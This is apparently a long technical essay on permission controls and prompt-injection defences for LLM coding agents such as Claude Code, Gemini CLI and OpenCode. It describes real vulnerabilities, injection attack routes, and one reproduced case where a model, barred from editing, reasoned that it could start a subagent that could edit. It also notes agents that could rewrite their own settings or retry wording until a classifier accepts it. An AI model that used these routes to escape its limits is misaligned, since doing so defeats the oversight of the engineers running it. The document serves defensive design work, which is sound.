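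Anthropic's classifier handles commands that a fixed list can't sort, but each check requires another model call, which adds delay and on some plans counts towards the customer's usage. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, objects to such checks in principle, arguing that one unpredictable component cannot reliably control another and that controls belong in ordinary code that engineers can test. The objection is convincing for limits that a builder can state exactly, such as a ban on the editing tool during planning, but less so for an unfamiliar command, where the alternatives are refusing it or interrupting the user. A sensible harness would apply the fixed rules first and never let the classifier override them.

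Most projects seem to leave such rules to the harness. Madatha examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public repositories and found that fewer than 1% declared permission boundaries, compared with 33% of GitHub Actions workflow files. Madatha calls the figure for agent files fragile because the search program could easily miss declarations.

### Limits from the operating system

A sandbox relies on the operating system to check what a running program tries to do, so it does not need to interpret the command that started the program. If a test script tries to open a protected file for writing, the system blocks it, however harmless the command looked. If a permission rule denies edits to a folder of secrets, Claude Code blocks edits by its own file tools and by the shell commands it recognises. A script that opens the files itself can still write to them, but a sandbox can stop that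 too.

Anthropic leaves Claude Code's sandbox off by default, and even when it is on, commands can write to the working directory, which holds the code the planner is not supposed to change. To make planning read-only, a builder has to turn on the sandbox, deny writes to that directory, and lift the restriction when acting begins. Claude Code applies changes to write restrictions during a running session, so the agent must not be able to edit the settings file and lift them itself.

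The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's file and web tools, external tool servers, and the user's own hook scripts run outside it. The harness must therefore still check edits during planning, unless the builder puts the entire agent in a container or virtual machine that can read the project but not write to it. A lighter option is Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime, which can enclose a whole agent without a container.

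By default, Claude Code also runs commands without the sandbox if the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may ask to rerun it outside, and an existing allow rule for that command also approves the rerun. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to true and `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents both. Commands that the user has excluded from the sandbox still run outside it, so a builder should check those exclusions too. Native Windows has no sandbox, so planning there needs a virtual machine or the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

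A sandbox and a permission check may also fail together if they rely on the same rule. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.259 to v2.1.260 Major Updates* (2026) describes a fault, fixed that September, in how Claude Code handled file rules with parentheses in the path. The harness discarded the rules as invalid and the sandbox ignored them too, so folders that users had marked read-only were writable. After setting up a read-only phase, a builder should try a harmless write to a test file through each route, including an edit, a shell command and a script.

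Strict limits prevent some useful investigation. Many test suites write temporary files or caches beside the code and will fail if they can't. The builder can give the planner a disposable copy of the repository, let the tests write there and delete it afterwards. Git, the version-control system, can create a second working copy called a worktree, but Yu warns that it isolates only changes to the repository. Tests in it can still reach the network, the machine's credentials and, in the payment company's case, the billing database. The company's tests therefore need a test database and an environment without the deployment key.

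### Reading with the network open

Limits on writing do not stop the agent from leaking customer data through a web search. Every web request sends out at least the address of the page, and whoever runs the receiving service can keep whatever is sent. An attacker might try to cause a leak by putting an instruction in a support ticket, and an agent could also cause one accidentally by searching the web for an error message that contains a customer's name.

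Snowflake's planning mode allows both steps of such a leak. The agent may run queries that read from the database, and it may search the web and fetch documentation. Each permission is reasonable for research and neither changes anything, but together they create a path for data to leak. Snowflake reports no such leak, and the risk depends on which tables the agent can read and on any other checks on its web requests.

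Claude Code's sandbox limits which sites shell commands can connect to. It starts with no permitted sites, and the user or the classifier decides whether to allow new ones. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the filter checks only the site's name and does not inspect encrypted traffic. If a company permits a site where anybody can open an account, the filter cannot distinguish the company's account from an attacker's. The list of permitted sites does not apply to Claude Code's web-fetching tool, which follows separate permission rules.

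Reading is much less restricted by default. Sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, including the files where developers commonly keep cloud credentials and login keys. To prevent this, a user has to explicitly deny access to the folders that hold those files or turn on the setting that blocks reads outside the project.

The classifier may catch many attempts to send data out. Willison (2026) discusses an evaluation in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. If those attacks were a random sample of what real attackers try, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.4%. But attackers adapt, and Willison wants independent confirmation. Data could also still leak if the project's own instructions tell the agent to run a malicious software package, since the package could collect and send the data itself.

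The safest arrangement for the payment-service agent is to block network access during planning and supply the code and the ticket in advance. The harness must still connect to the model, but it can do so from outside the sandbox where the planner's commands run. If the engineer needs current documentation, a separate agent with no access to the repository or customer records can fetch it. The planner should treat what that agent returns as untrusted text.

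## Controlling mode changes and inherited permissions

The limits of planning mode apply only while the session stays in that mode, and a session can end up in a more permissive mode than its user chose. A project's settings file may select a more permissive mode, or the agent may edit its own settings. The harness may use looser defaults when nobody is present. A subagent or resumed session may also start with different permissions from the session it came from.

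### When a repository sets the mode

Coding agents read settings from the project they work on so that a team can share them. Anyone who can commit to the project can change those settings, and a developer may open a stranger's repository without reading them. Claude Code therefore shows a trust dialog the first time a user opens a folder. CVE-2026-33068 is a flaw in how it decided whether to show that dialog. According to NVD, versions before 2.1.53 worked in this order:

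1. Claude Code read the permission mode from the settings files, including the one in the repository.
2. It decided whether to show the trust dialog, and skipped it if the repository had set `bypassPermissions`.
3. It started the session in that mode.

The same setting also turned off nearly every later approval prompt.

NVD and GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) records that version 2.1.53 fixes the flaw, but doesn't describe the new order for loading settings and showing the trust dialog. A safe order has to keep the repository's settings from affecting the trust decision, so the harness would read the user's and the administrator's settings, show the dialog, and apply the repository's settings only if the user accepts.

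GitLab says that users with automatic updates already had the fix when the advisory came out on 19 March 2026. The next day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation but rated the possible technical impact as total, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026).

Even with the right order, a user might trust a folder without noticing that its settings turn off the prompts. Claude Code has ignored `bypassPermissions` in project settings altogether since version 2.1.257, a further change that Morph's vendor guide, *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026), dates to 1 September 2026.

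According to Anthropic, Claude Code now applies a project's allow rules only after the user trusts the folder, but applies its deny and ask rules immediately because they only restrict permissions. A project can also supply `.claude/settings.local.json`, a settings file that looks personal. If the repository's version history includes that file, Claude Code treats it like any other project file. Checking the history requires running Git, which can run scripts from the repository, so in an interactive session Claude Code waits until the user trusts the folder before checking.

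A repository can sometimes widen a session's permissions. In a terminal, a project's starting mode takes precedence over the one in the user's own settings. If the project sets `acceptEdits`, a developer who had chosen Manual mode no longer sees a prompt for each edit.

According to Anthropic's September 2026 documentation, Claude Code ignored a project's `auto` setting but then used its built-in default instead of the user's own setting. On the Pro, Max and Team plans, that default was already `auto`, so a project that set `auto` could cause a developer on one of those plans to start in that mode even if they had chosen Manual.

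A user can avoid both cases by passing `--permission-mode` at launch, which overrides the starting mode in any settings file. An administrator can set the starting mode for a whole company in managed settings, which override the project's. The VS Code extension doesn't read the starting mode from project settings.

### Settings the agent can edit

An agent that is allowed to edit a project can also change its own permissions if they are set in an ordinary project file. An instruction in a support ticket could prompt this change, and an engineer reviewing forty changed files could easily miss one line in a settings file.

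Claude Code keeps a list of protected paths to prevent this. The list includes Git's own folder, some editors' configuration, and the `.claude` folder, which stores the project's settings and subagent definitions. According to Anthropic (2026), Claude Code also prompts the user before editing shell startup files and build-tool settings, even in `acceptEdits` mode. Those files don't set the agent's permissions, but other programs later run them or apply their settings, outside the harness's checks.

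The harness checks protected paths before allow rules in settings files, so a standing rule that permits edits to `.claude` has no effect on writes there. In `auto` mode the classifier reviews writes to protected paths, and in `bypassPermissions` mode they run without review.

A user can remove much of this protection by accepting a single prompt. When the agent tries to edit a file in the project's `.claude` folder, the prompt may include an option to allow edits to that folder for the rest of the session. An engineer who chooses this option so that the agent can fix a helper script also allows it to edit the settings file in the same folder.

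An agent could also widen its permissions without touching the settings. Anthropic says the classifier by default blocks an agent from sending keystrokes to its own terminal window to operate Claude Code's menus, starting another agent without approvals or a sandbox, or writing to saved session transcripts. The transcripts matter because Claude Code uses them to restore a session's state when a user resumes it. These blocks depend on a model detecting the attempt and apply only where the classifier is reviewing actions.

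For firmer protection, the builder can use the setting `permissions.blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, which makes Claude Code's file tools refuse to write to settings files in every mode. As with other file rules, the builder also needs a sandbox to stop scripts from writing to them. Better still, an administrator's account can own the settings files, so that the operating system refuses any change by the account the agent runs under. The builder can confirm this by attempting a harmless edit from the agent's account.

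### When nobody is there to answer

An automated job can't answer a trust dialog, so the harness needs a rule for whether to trust the folder. Gemini CLI used to trust it automatically. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces the 24 April 2026 advisory, which covers this flaw and a related one and has the maximum severity score of 10.0.

In interactive use, Gemini CLI required the user to trust a folder before it loaded the folder's configuration and environment variables. In unattended runs, it loaded them automatically. Some projects run Gemini CLI on pull requests from outsiders, so the folder contains an outsider's files. An attacker could put malicious environment variables in the folder's `.gemini` directory and use them to run code on the machine. Training the model to resist prompt injection would not prevent this, because the harness loads the variables itself.

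The second flaw was in `--yolo`, the mode in which Gemini CLI runs tool calls without asking. Users could write an allowlist to limit the agent to a few commands, but in this mode the harness ignored the detailed limits. In the advisory's example, an entry that permitted only `echo` let the agent run any shell command. Google had recommended a strict allowlist for jobs that sort issues submitted by the public. People who followed that advice and also used `--yolo` had much less protection than they thought, and an attacker could exploit this through prompt injection in an issue.

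Version 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI fixes both flaws, as does version 0.1.22 of the GitHub Action that runs it. Unattended runs now need explicit trust, and the allowlist now applies under `--yolo`. The Action normally fetches the latest Gemini CLI, but a workflow pinned to an older version won't get the fixes until the team updates that version.

The fix can also break existing jobs by stopping them from loading their settings. A team can get them loading again by setting one variable, `GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE`. The advisory tells teams that process untrusted input to harden the workflow before setting it. The harness can't detect whether they did, so a hurried team may skip the hardening and turn automatic trust back on.

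Claude Code has similar problems in non-interactive runs, where it never shows the trust dialog. It ignores a project's allow rules unless somebody has trusted that exact folder, but according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, it automatically trusts hooks in settings files. Hooks are scripts, so a job that checks out an outsider's branch could run the outsider's code before anyone has reviewed it. To prevent this, a builder can limit such jobs to reviewed code or use `--setting-sources` to exclude the project's settings.

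Claude Code's allow rules don't restrict anything in `bypassPermissions`, because that mode already runs almost everything. `dontAsk` is the right mode for an unattended agent limited to a fixed list of commands, because it refuses nearly all calls that would otherwise prompt for approval. The builder should set it with a launch flag and check which mode the session reports, since Anthropic's cloud sessions silently ignore `dontAsk` in settings files.

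When `auto` mode runs non-interactively, there is usually nobody to prompt after repeated blocks, so the harness refuses the action and the agent keeps working. An agent following an injected instruction may then make many more attempts to find wording that the classifier accepts.

### What a subagent inherits

Restricting an agent does little good if it can start another agent that lacks the restriction. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had this problem in late 2025. Its planning mode prohibited edits, but the harness started each subagent with the default permissions for its type. A planning agent could therefore start a general-purpose subagent and have it create and edit files. The user who reported the fault noticed it by chance, then deliberately reproduced it by encouraging the model. In that run, the model reasoned that it could not edit files itself but could start a subagent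 that could. This single reproduction doesn't show how often models do this unprompted.

BYK (2026), a contributor to OpenCode, described a second way out of its experimental planning mode. Subagents could call the tool that ends planning, and if the user confirmed the call by mistake, the whole session switched to acting. BYK proposed withholding the tools for entering and leaving planning mode from every subagent. Claude Code similarly gives no subagent the tool for entering planning mode, and it gives the tool for leaving only to subagents whose own definition sets planning mode.

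Other fixes limit which subagents can start. While the parent agent is planning, one harness, whose code is on GitCode, replaces a general-purpose subagent with one configured for exploration. This also keeps the subagent from wasting turns on writes that would be refused. OpenCode has a setting that controls which subagents an agent may start, and an example on Mintlify denies all of them by default.

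In Claude Code, a subagent's definition can specify a permission mode, but the main session's mode determines whether the harness uses it. The table lists the rules as of late 2026.

| Main session's mode | Subagent's mode |
|---|---|
| `plan` | `plan`, whatever the definition names; members of an agent team follow separate rules |
| `acceptEdits`, `auto` or `bypassPermissions` | The same as the main session |
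| `default` (Manual) or `dontAsk` | The mode in the definition, or the main session's if it names none; never `bypassPermissions`, and `auto` only where available |

The last row shows a case where a subagent can do more than its parent. A subagent defined with `acceptEdits` can change files in the project without asking, even when the engineer is working in Manual mode and expects to approve every edit. Manual mode also doesn't require approval to start a subagent. Until version 2.1.267, the definition could also specify `bypassPermissions`.

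A contributor can add such a definition to the repository. A running session loads new or changed definitions within seconds if their folder existed when the session started, so an agent that gets permission to edit `.claude` could write itself a less restricted subagent. Anthropic ignores the mode in definitions from plugins for security reasons, and the same reasoning seems to apply to definitions from a repository. Until Anthropic ignores the mode in those too, a team can review the files for a `permissionMode` line or deny particular subagents by name.

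Under strict inheritance, if a subagent has to fix the formatting of 200 files, a parent in Manual mode would pass 200 approval prompts to the engineer. A grant limited to that task and the files' folder would avoid these prompts without giving the subagent a wider mode.

Inheriting everything can be dangerous too. Anthropic warns that subagents may behave less cautiously than the main agent, and that under `bypassPermissions` they get full access to the system without any prompts. PromptArmor's *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs* found that some users could not have known which permissions their subagents had. Anthropic promised in its documentation that subagents in one feature, dynamic workflows, would always run in `acceptEdits`, but they inherited the session's mode, which could be much more permissive. The promised behaviour would also have been a problem, because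 it would have given subagents of a Manual session more freedom than the session itself.

### Which mode a resumed session starts in

When a user resumes an old session, the harness must either restore the mode the session ended in or apply the mode a new session would get. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) reports that some sessions that had ended in planning mode resumed outside it, both in VS Code and in certain non-interactive runs. Anthropic fixed the fault in August 2026. Before the fix, an engineer could have returned to a half-finished plan with an agent that was free to act on it.

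The current rules depend on how the user resumes a session. The table follows Anthropic's *Manage sessions* and assumes that new interactive sessions start in `auto`, new non-interactive ones start in Manual, and no flag or settings file sets another mode.

| How the user resumes | Session ended in Manual | Session ended in planning mode |
|---|---|---|
| `claude --continue`, or `--resume` with a session's ID or unique name | Manual | `plan` |
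| Choosing from the list of sessions at launch | `auto` | `plan` |
| `/resume` from inside a session in `auto` | `auto` | `plan`, unless the conversation was already open earlier in the same run |
| `claude -p --continue` without a tool for answering prompts | Manual | Manual |

An engineer who wants to keep reviewing each change can therefore lose that review by picking the session from a list instead of typing its name. The conversation looks the same in both cases, so the engineer has to check the mode shown in the status bar.

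A copied session also doesn't inherit plan mode. Claude Code's `--fork-session` copies the conversation so that the user can try a different approach, but the copy starts in the same mode as a new session. Here that is `auto`, and the copied conversation may contain a plan that nobody has approved. Passing `--permission-mode plan` with `--fork-session` starts the copy in plan mode.

Denying an agent a tool can also loosen its restrictions. An administrator who wants the agent to plan but never act might deny it the tool for leaving planning mode. Without that tool, the agent couldn't present its plan, so Claude Code won't restore planning mode when a session resumes. The session starts in the default mode instead, which may be `auto`. Denying the editing tools and the shell would be a better way to keep the agent read-only.

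A Claude Code session that ended in `bypassPermissions`, the widest permission mode, returns to that mode when resumed from a terminal only if the user enables it again. But Anthropic notes that a background session started in that mode stays in it when the supervising program restarts the session. Restrictions in a file passed with `--settings` don't carry over to a resumed session unless the user passes the file again, so lasting limits belong in the standard settings files, which Claude Code rereads at each launch.

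### Rules for widening permissions

These cases suggest that a harness may narrow permissions automatically but should widen them only when the user or an administrator agrees. For subagents, the harness can apply this rule to each call by taking the stricter of two decisions. Let the possible decisions be ordered allow < ask < deny. For a call u, let d_parent(u) be the decision the parent's permissions give and d_own(u) the one the subagent's definition gives. The harness then uses:

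d_child(u) = max(d_parent(u), d_own(u))

A subagent can never do more than its parent, whatever its own definition allows. If the parent must ask before editing a file and the subagent's definition allows the edit, the result is "ask". If the parent may run the tests and the definition forbids it, the result is "deny". Any permission request must go to the user, because a parent agent that could answer it would be widening permissions itself.

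The same formula works for a repository's settings, with the user's decision in place of the parent's. Claude Code does this for Remote Control, a feature for operating a session from another device. Anthropic changed it so that a repository's settings can turn off automatic connection but can't turn it on.

The harness has to compare how each mode would handle the actual call. Comparing mode names is not enough, because a broad standing grant can make Manual less strict than `auto`.

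A decision should also lapse if the mode changes before the harness uses it. If the user switches modes while the classifier is still checking an action, Claude Code discards the verdict if it would not have run that check in the new mode. It then asks the user or, in `dontAsk` mode, refuses the action.

Deny rules should apply in every mode, so the harness has to check them before it checks the mode, as Claude Code does. Permission checks can still have faults. Anthropic records that version 2.1.74 fixed one that let a user's allow rules override an organisation's ask rules.

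Mods are extensions that can take part in permission checks. Currently, a mod the user has installed can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has no managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login. Even then, the mod can't approve a write during planning. A company that relies on deny rules should deploy managed settings, which by default prevent mods from overriding those rules.

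### Settings for the payment-service agent

The payment company can apply most of these rules through managed settings, which neither its engineers nor the agent can override. The administrator makes `plan` the starting mode for terminal sessions and disables `bypassPermissions`. A repository can then no longer set the starting mode, and planning mode still blocks edits. Engineers can still switch to `auto` or Manual when they are ready to act.

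The administrator also adds an ask rule for the deployment command. In an interactive session, Claude Code asks the engineer before running any matching command, even in `auto` mode or when a subagent makes the call. In `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code refuses the command. But the rule matches only the text of a command, and the agent might start the same deployment in another way, so the company should keep the deployment key in a separate deployment service, outside the agent's environment.

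The team requires a second engineer to review any change to the repository's `.claude` folder. It also removes `permissionMode` from the subagent definitions, so when an engineer approves the plan for the retry code and chooses to review edits by hand, the subagents' edits need approval too.

Each night, the job starts a new session using only the reviewed main branch, with `--permission-mode dontAsk` and an allow rule for the exact test command. It excludes the project's settings so that hooks from the repository don't run. This also excludes the project's deny rules, so the administrator copies any that the job needs into the managed settings. If the tests fail, the job can report the failure but can't edit the code or deploy, and an engineer starts a planning session in the morning.

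## Keeping untrusted content from shaping the plan

In that morning planning session, the agent can't change any code until the engineer approves a plan. But before writing the plan, it reads sources such as the customer's ticket, the log of the failed tests and perhaps a library that strangers maintain. An instruction planted in any of these can end up in the plan.

### Corrupted plans and corrupted steps

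In an agent split into a planner and an executor, hostile text tends to do more damage if it reaches the planner. An executor that follows an injected instruction spoils its current subtask, but a planner that does so can write the attacker's goal into every later subtask, which the executor then carries out like any other.

*PEAR* measures the difference on a benchmark of 84 user tasks in banking, workplace chat, travel and office administration, adapted from AgentDojo, another benchmark for prompt injection. The researchers combined these tasks with attacks meant either to cause a harmful action, such as a recurring payment to the attacker, or to leak private data. They inserted the attack text at one of three points in the exchange between planner and executor. The table gives the share of attacks that caused the harmful action.

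| Where the attack text enters | GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's first input | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| The subtask that the planner sends to the executor | 60.6% | 85.4% |
| The result that the executor sends back | 76.1% | 77.9% |

The planner was the worst place for the text in both model families, but the margin over the subtask was 21 points for the GPT models and only 3 for Gemini. When the researchers altered an agent's system prompt instead, the planner was again the weaker point for GPT (84.4% against 70.9%), while the rates for Gemini were nearly equal. *PEAR* counts the last row of the table as an attack on the executor, but the planner reads that message before it plans again, which may be why the GPT models did worse there than in the row above.

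These rates apply once hostile text has reached an agent's messages or system prompt. A customer who files a ticket can't write to either directly, so the rates don't measure how often an attack through a ticket would succeed. They do suggest that a builder who protects only the planner will leave a serious weakness in the executor.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads

Plan-then-execute protects the planner by having it finish before any untrusted text arrives. Suppose the payment company also has an agent for refunds, and a support worker asks it to refund the customer in ticket 4417 if the company charged them twice. The work then goes as follows:

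1. The planner receives the request and a list of tools. It does not receive the ticket.
2. It writes a plan: read the ticket, extract the charge reference and the account number for the refund, look up the charge, and send the refund if there are two charges.
3. The harness stores the plan and accepts no further changes to it.
4. The executor reads the ticket, then works through the remaining steps in order.

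Del Rosario and colleagues add that the harness should give the executor only the tool that the current step needs. The executor then cannot send money while it is reading the ticket, whatever the ticket contains.

They credit the pattern with control-flow integrity, a term from software security. An agent's control flow is the choice and order of its tool calls, and its data flow is the movement of values from one call to the next. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines a control-flow plan as a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order for any results the tools may return. Given the results so far, r₁, …, rᵢ, the plan π selects the next tool as π(r₁, …, rᵢ). By the paper's definition, an agent has control-flow integrity if it stays within such a plan and the plan depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information.

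A ticket with instructions to email out the customer list has no effect on the sequence, because the plan π contains no email step. The ticket can still influence which branch the agent takes. If the plan has the agent send a refund only after finding two charges, whoever supplies the charge reference can partly influence whether a refund goes out.

The definition also depends on what counts as trusted. A planner has to know which tools exist, so it reads their names and descriptions. A malicious supplier can therefore write a description that steers the plan before the agent opens any documents. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) tested a planner that avoids this by working from imaginary tools, which a model derives from the request alone. The system then matches these to real tools. The matching failed in about three quarters of runs, and the agent completed 14.1% of its tasks, compared with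 53.0% when the planner read the real descriptions. Most companies will find it more practical to review each tool before installing it.

### A correct plan with the wrong account number

Suppose a fraudster learns the reference of another customer's double charge. The fraudster files ticket 4417, quotes that reference and gives their own account number for the refund. The agent makes only the calls in its plan, in the right order. It reads the ticket, extracts both values, finds two charges and sends the refund to the fraudster's account.

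The ticket contained no instruction to the model, so a filter for injected instructions would have found nothing. Del Rosario and colleagues acknowledge the same gap, using the example of a plan to summarise a web page and email the summary to the chief executive. The email goes out as planned, with whatever the page's owner put in it. To close this gap, the harness has to check the values in each call as well as the sequence of calls.

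One approach is to compare each call with what the user asked for. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, let an ordinary agent choose its steps as it goes, and add an isolated planner that receives only the user's instruction and the tool definitions. That planner writes a set of reference actions, each consisting of a tool and its arguments. PlanGuard intercepts every call the agent attempts and applies three rules:

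1. If the call matches a reference action exactly, it runs.
2. If no reference action uses that tool, PlanGuard blocks the call.
3. If the tool is in the set but the arguments differ, another model judges whether the difference is harmless, as it would be between "last_week" and "lastweek".

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on 1,054 attack cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, using one model, DeepSeek-V3.2. They told the agent to obey any command it found in a tool's output, so that the model's own caution would not hide weaknesses in the defence. Attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time without PlanGuard and never with it. The false alarm rate was 1.49%, but without the third rule's model it was 27% in the cases about direct harm and 38% in those about stealing data.

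The zero on InjecAgent is less reassuring for refunds. The benchmark has 17 tools for users' tasks and 62 for attackers' goals, so most attacks probably call a tool outside the reference set and fail at the second rule. The fraudster's refund uses a tool in the set, so it would reach the third rule. The isolated planner has no access to the right account number, because it isn't in the support worker's request, and the judging model has no billing record to check the number against. The judging model also reads reasoning that the agent wrote after seeing the ticket, so hostile text may reach it indirectly. The reference actions have no order or count, so a second identical refund would also match. A company refunding double charges should probably limit repeat refunds.

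### Recording where each value came from

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, bases its decision on where a value came from. It builds on the two-model arrangement that Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. If the program needs an account number from a ticket, it calls the quarantined model, which returns a value in the requested format.

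An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the interpreter attaches a record to each value, stating its sources and who may read it. The privileged model never sees the values, only the names of the variables that hold them. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that inspects the arguments and their records, then allows or refuses the call.

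The payment company could write a policy that blocks any refund unless the account number came from its billing records. The fraudster's number came from the ticket, so the interpreter would block the call. A better plan would take only the charge reference from the ticket and look up the account that paid the original charge. The fraudster's ticket could then do little more than trigger a refund to the victim's own account.

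The policy still needs care because the ticket determines which billing record the agent opens. It has to allow that influence but reject an account number taken from the ticket itself. Girrens and Wang observe that such policies can express distinctions that simple labels cannot, but that the protection depends on how well people write the policies for each tool. Nikolaou and colleagues have extended CaMeL to reject some bad plans before any tool runs.

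Defences of this kind can greatly reduce an agent's usefulness, meaning the share of users' tasks that it completes. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) used newly generated attacks because a recent model with no defence resisted every attack in a selection of existing test cases. Of the new attacks, 17.5% succeeded without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL. But usefulness was only 27.5% with CaMeL, compared with 90% for another defence that let through 7.5% of the attacks. All the published rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a set of 40 cases. If so, CaMeL stopped only two more attacks than the other defence, which is weak evidence that it is safer, whereas the difference in usefulness is large.

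CaMeL also needs a model that can write its plan as a working program. *CapLite* (2026) reports one run in which a very small model made 30 model calls under CaMeL without running a tool, and another model returned no code. CapLite is a simpler design for small models. The agent commits to its writes before it reads anything, and a separate component carries them out after the reading is done.

With capable models, planning in advance can save money. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL to 17 desktop tasks, with five attempts at each, for $5.40 in model fees. The same tasks cost $76.07 under FIDES, which also labels data but lets its planner keep alternating between planning and tool use.

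### When one agent instructs another

An agent protected by CaMeL trusts its user's instruction, which may be a mistake when the user is another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with an orchestrator, an agent that reads a database and an agent that sends notifications, each running CaMeL separately. The researchers asked the orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

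The first two agents kept to their plans. The orchestrator's program then inserted the summary, which contained the planted instruction, into the notification agent's instructions. The notification agent treated all of this text as its user's request and wrote a plan with an extra step that emailed the data out. The system as a whole therefore lacked control-flow integrity, even though each agent had it.

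Multi-CaMeL fixes this by sending the instruction and the data through separate channels, and the receiving agent's planner reads only the instruction. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models. The tests ran with CaMeL's policies on values switched off, so the figures cover added or altered steps but not values such as the fraudster's account number.

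The separate channels made hardly any difference on the benchmark. The demonstration is the stronger reason to use them, because an attacker who knows the design will target the boundary between agents. The payment company's coding agent creates such a boundary whenever it starts a subagent. If it pastes the customer's ticket into the task description, the subagent receives the customer's words as part of its instructions.

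### Keeping the labels between requests

Untrusted data can also affect a later task if the agent stores it. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed. If the planner reads the stored invoice, the instruction can change the plan. Even if the plan doesn't change, the payment may go to the attacker's account.

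The SPA design plans once for each request. The plan is a list of steps in a small language with no free-form code, so a checker can trace every value through it before any tool runs. SPA stores each result with two labels, one for confidentiality and one for integrity, which here means trustworthiness. Later planners receive a description of a stored result, such as "invoice from Acme", but not its contents. When a later plan uses the result, it keeps its original labels.

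Let C(v) be the confidentiality level of v and I(v) its integrity level. A value s may flow to a destination d, such as a field in a payment call, only if

C(s) ⊑ C(d) and I(d) ⊑ I(s),

where ⊑ means "is no higher than". The first condition keeps secret data out of less protected places. The second keeps untrustworthy data out of actions that require better. A value derived from several others is as confidential as the most confidential of them and only as trustworthy as the least.

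For the refund, SPA gives the ticket low integrity, so the account number extracted from it has low integrity too. Sending money requires high integrity, so the checker rejects the whole plan. It would also reject the improved plan that looks up the account in the billing records, because the charge reference came from the ticket and the lookup result inherits its low integrity. The support worker can avoid this by typing the charge reference into the request, since SPA gives values in the request the request's own labels. The refund then no longer depends on the ticket, provided the plan doesn't make the payment conditional on the ticket's contents.

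This strictness explains much of SPA's downside. Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 949 attack runs, using a small model, GPT-5.4 nano. They then split the tasks into sequences of requests to test stored results.

| Test | Labels | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Off | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| Single requests | On | 0.0% | 29.0% |
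| Sequences of requests | Off | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| Sequences of requests | On | 0.2% | 35.3% |

Fixing the plan provided nearly all of the protection here. With single requests, turning on the labels stopped the last four successful attacks, all on the same banking task, but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. SPA had already rejected the plan in two of the runs counted as successes in the last row, so the benchmark probably miscounted them.

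The labels still have value. AgentDojo's attack mainly plants instructions in tool results, which a fixed plan already resists, and Girrens and Wang concede that it barely tests attacks that lie dormant in stored data. When they let later planners read the stored contents, the attack rate rose only to 0.6%. A company whose agent sends money has good reason to accept the drawbacks of label checks on the payment tool, but less reason to apply them to every tool. Girrens and Wang suggest setting separate requirements for individual arguments, or raising a value's integrity after an explicit check.

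### Letting each source narrow the agent's permissions

A company already keeps records of who may do what. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, use those records in place of new labels. Their system notes every person or agent whose information has influenced an action, and permits the action only if all of them could have performed it themselves. If X is the set of those influences and P(u, a) means that u may perform action a, the permitted actions are

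Permitted(X) = {a : P(u, a) for every u in X}.

Reading another source can add a member to X but never remove one, and if X ⊆ Y, then Permitted(Y) ⊆ Permitted(X). Reading more sources can therefore never expand what the agent may do. The system does not need to detect injected instructions to enforce this rule. Once the refund agent has read the customer's ticket, X includes the customer. Customers have no permission to send refunds, so the system refuses the payment.

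It refuses an honest customer's refund for the same reason. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt partly address this by planning the order of reading. If the support worker asks for a status update to the team and a summary of the ticket, the agent can post the update first, while only the support worker has influenced it. It can also open the ticket in an isolated branch of the work. Neither approach helps when the action depends on the ticket, as a refund does. The rule is even more restrictive for a coding agent, because a fix inherits the influences of everything the agent read while writing it. If the rule were applied literally, the company could never let an agent deploy a repair based on a customer's report.

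Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that the rule prevents an influencing party from gaining permissions through the agent, under five assumptions:

- Every action passes through the check.
- The records identify everyone who influenced the action.
- The software applies the rule correctly.
- The action that runs is the one that the system checked, under current permissions.
- The set of influences is known and not empty.

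The second condition is the hardest to meet. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into a new document and the system records only the employee as its author, X does not include the stranger and the proof no longer applies.

The experiments are limited evidence of how the rule would work in everyday use. Conflux's AgentDojo runs involved only reading data, so they did not test whether the rule blocks harmful actions. A separate exercise used 351 symbolic scenarios and no language model. In that exercise, checking only the requester, as many systems do, let all 48 dangerous scenarios through. The rule wrongly refused 35 of 208 legitimate tasks when it counted everyone who might have written a document, and none when it counted only the authenticated writers. The design therefore depends heavily on good authorship records, which few companies will have for the text inside tickets and emails.

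### When the agent must read before it can plan

The main objection to all plan-first designs is that an agent can't plan many tasks, such as debugging, before it has read anything. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a case in which the user wants the agent to follow instructions in what it reads, as when an engineer asks it to install a library by following the library's own guide. A design that bars those instructions from the plan can't complete that task.

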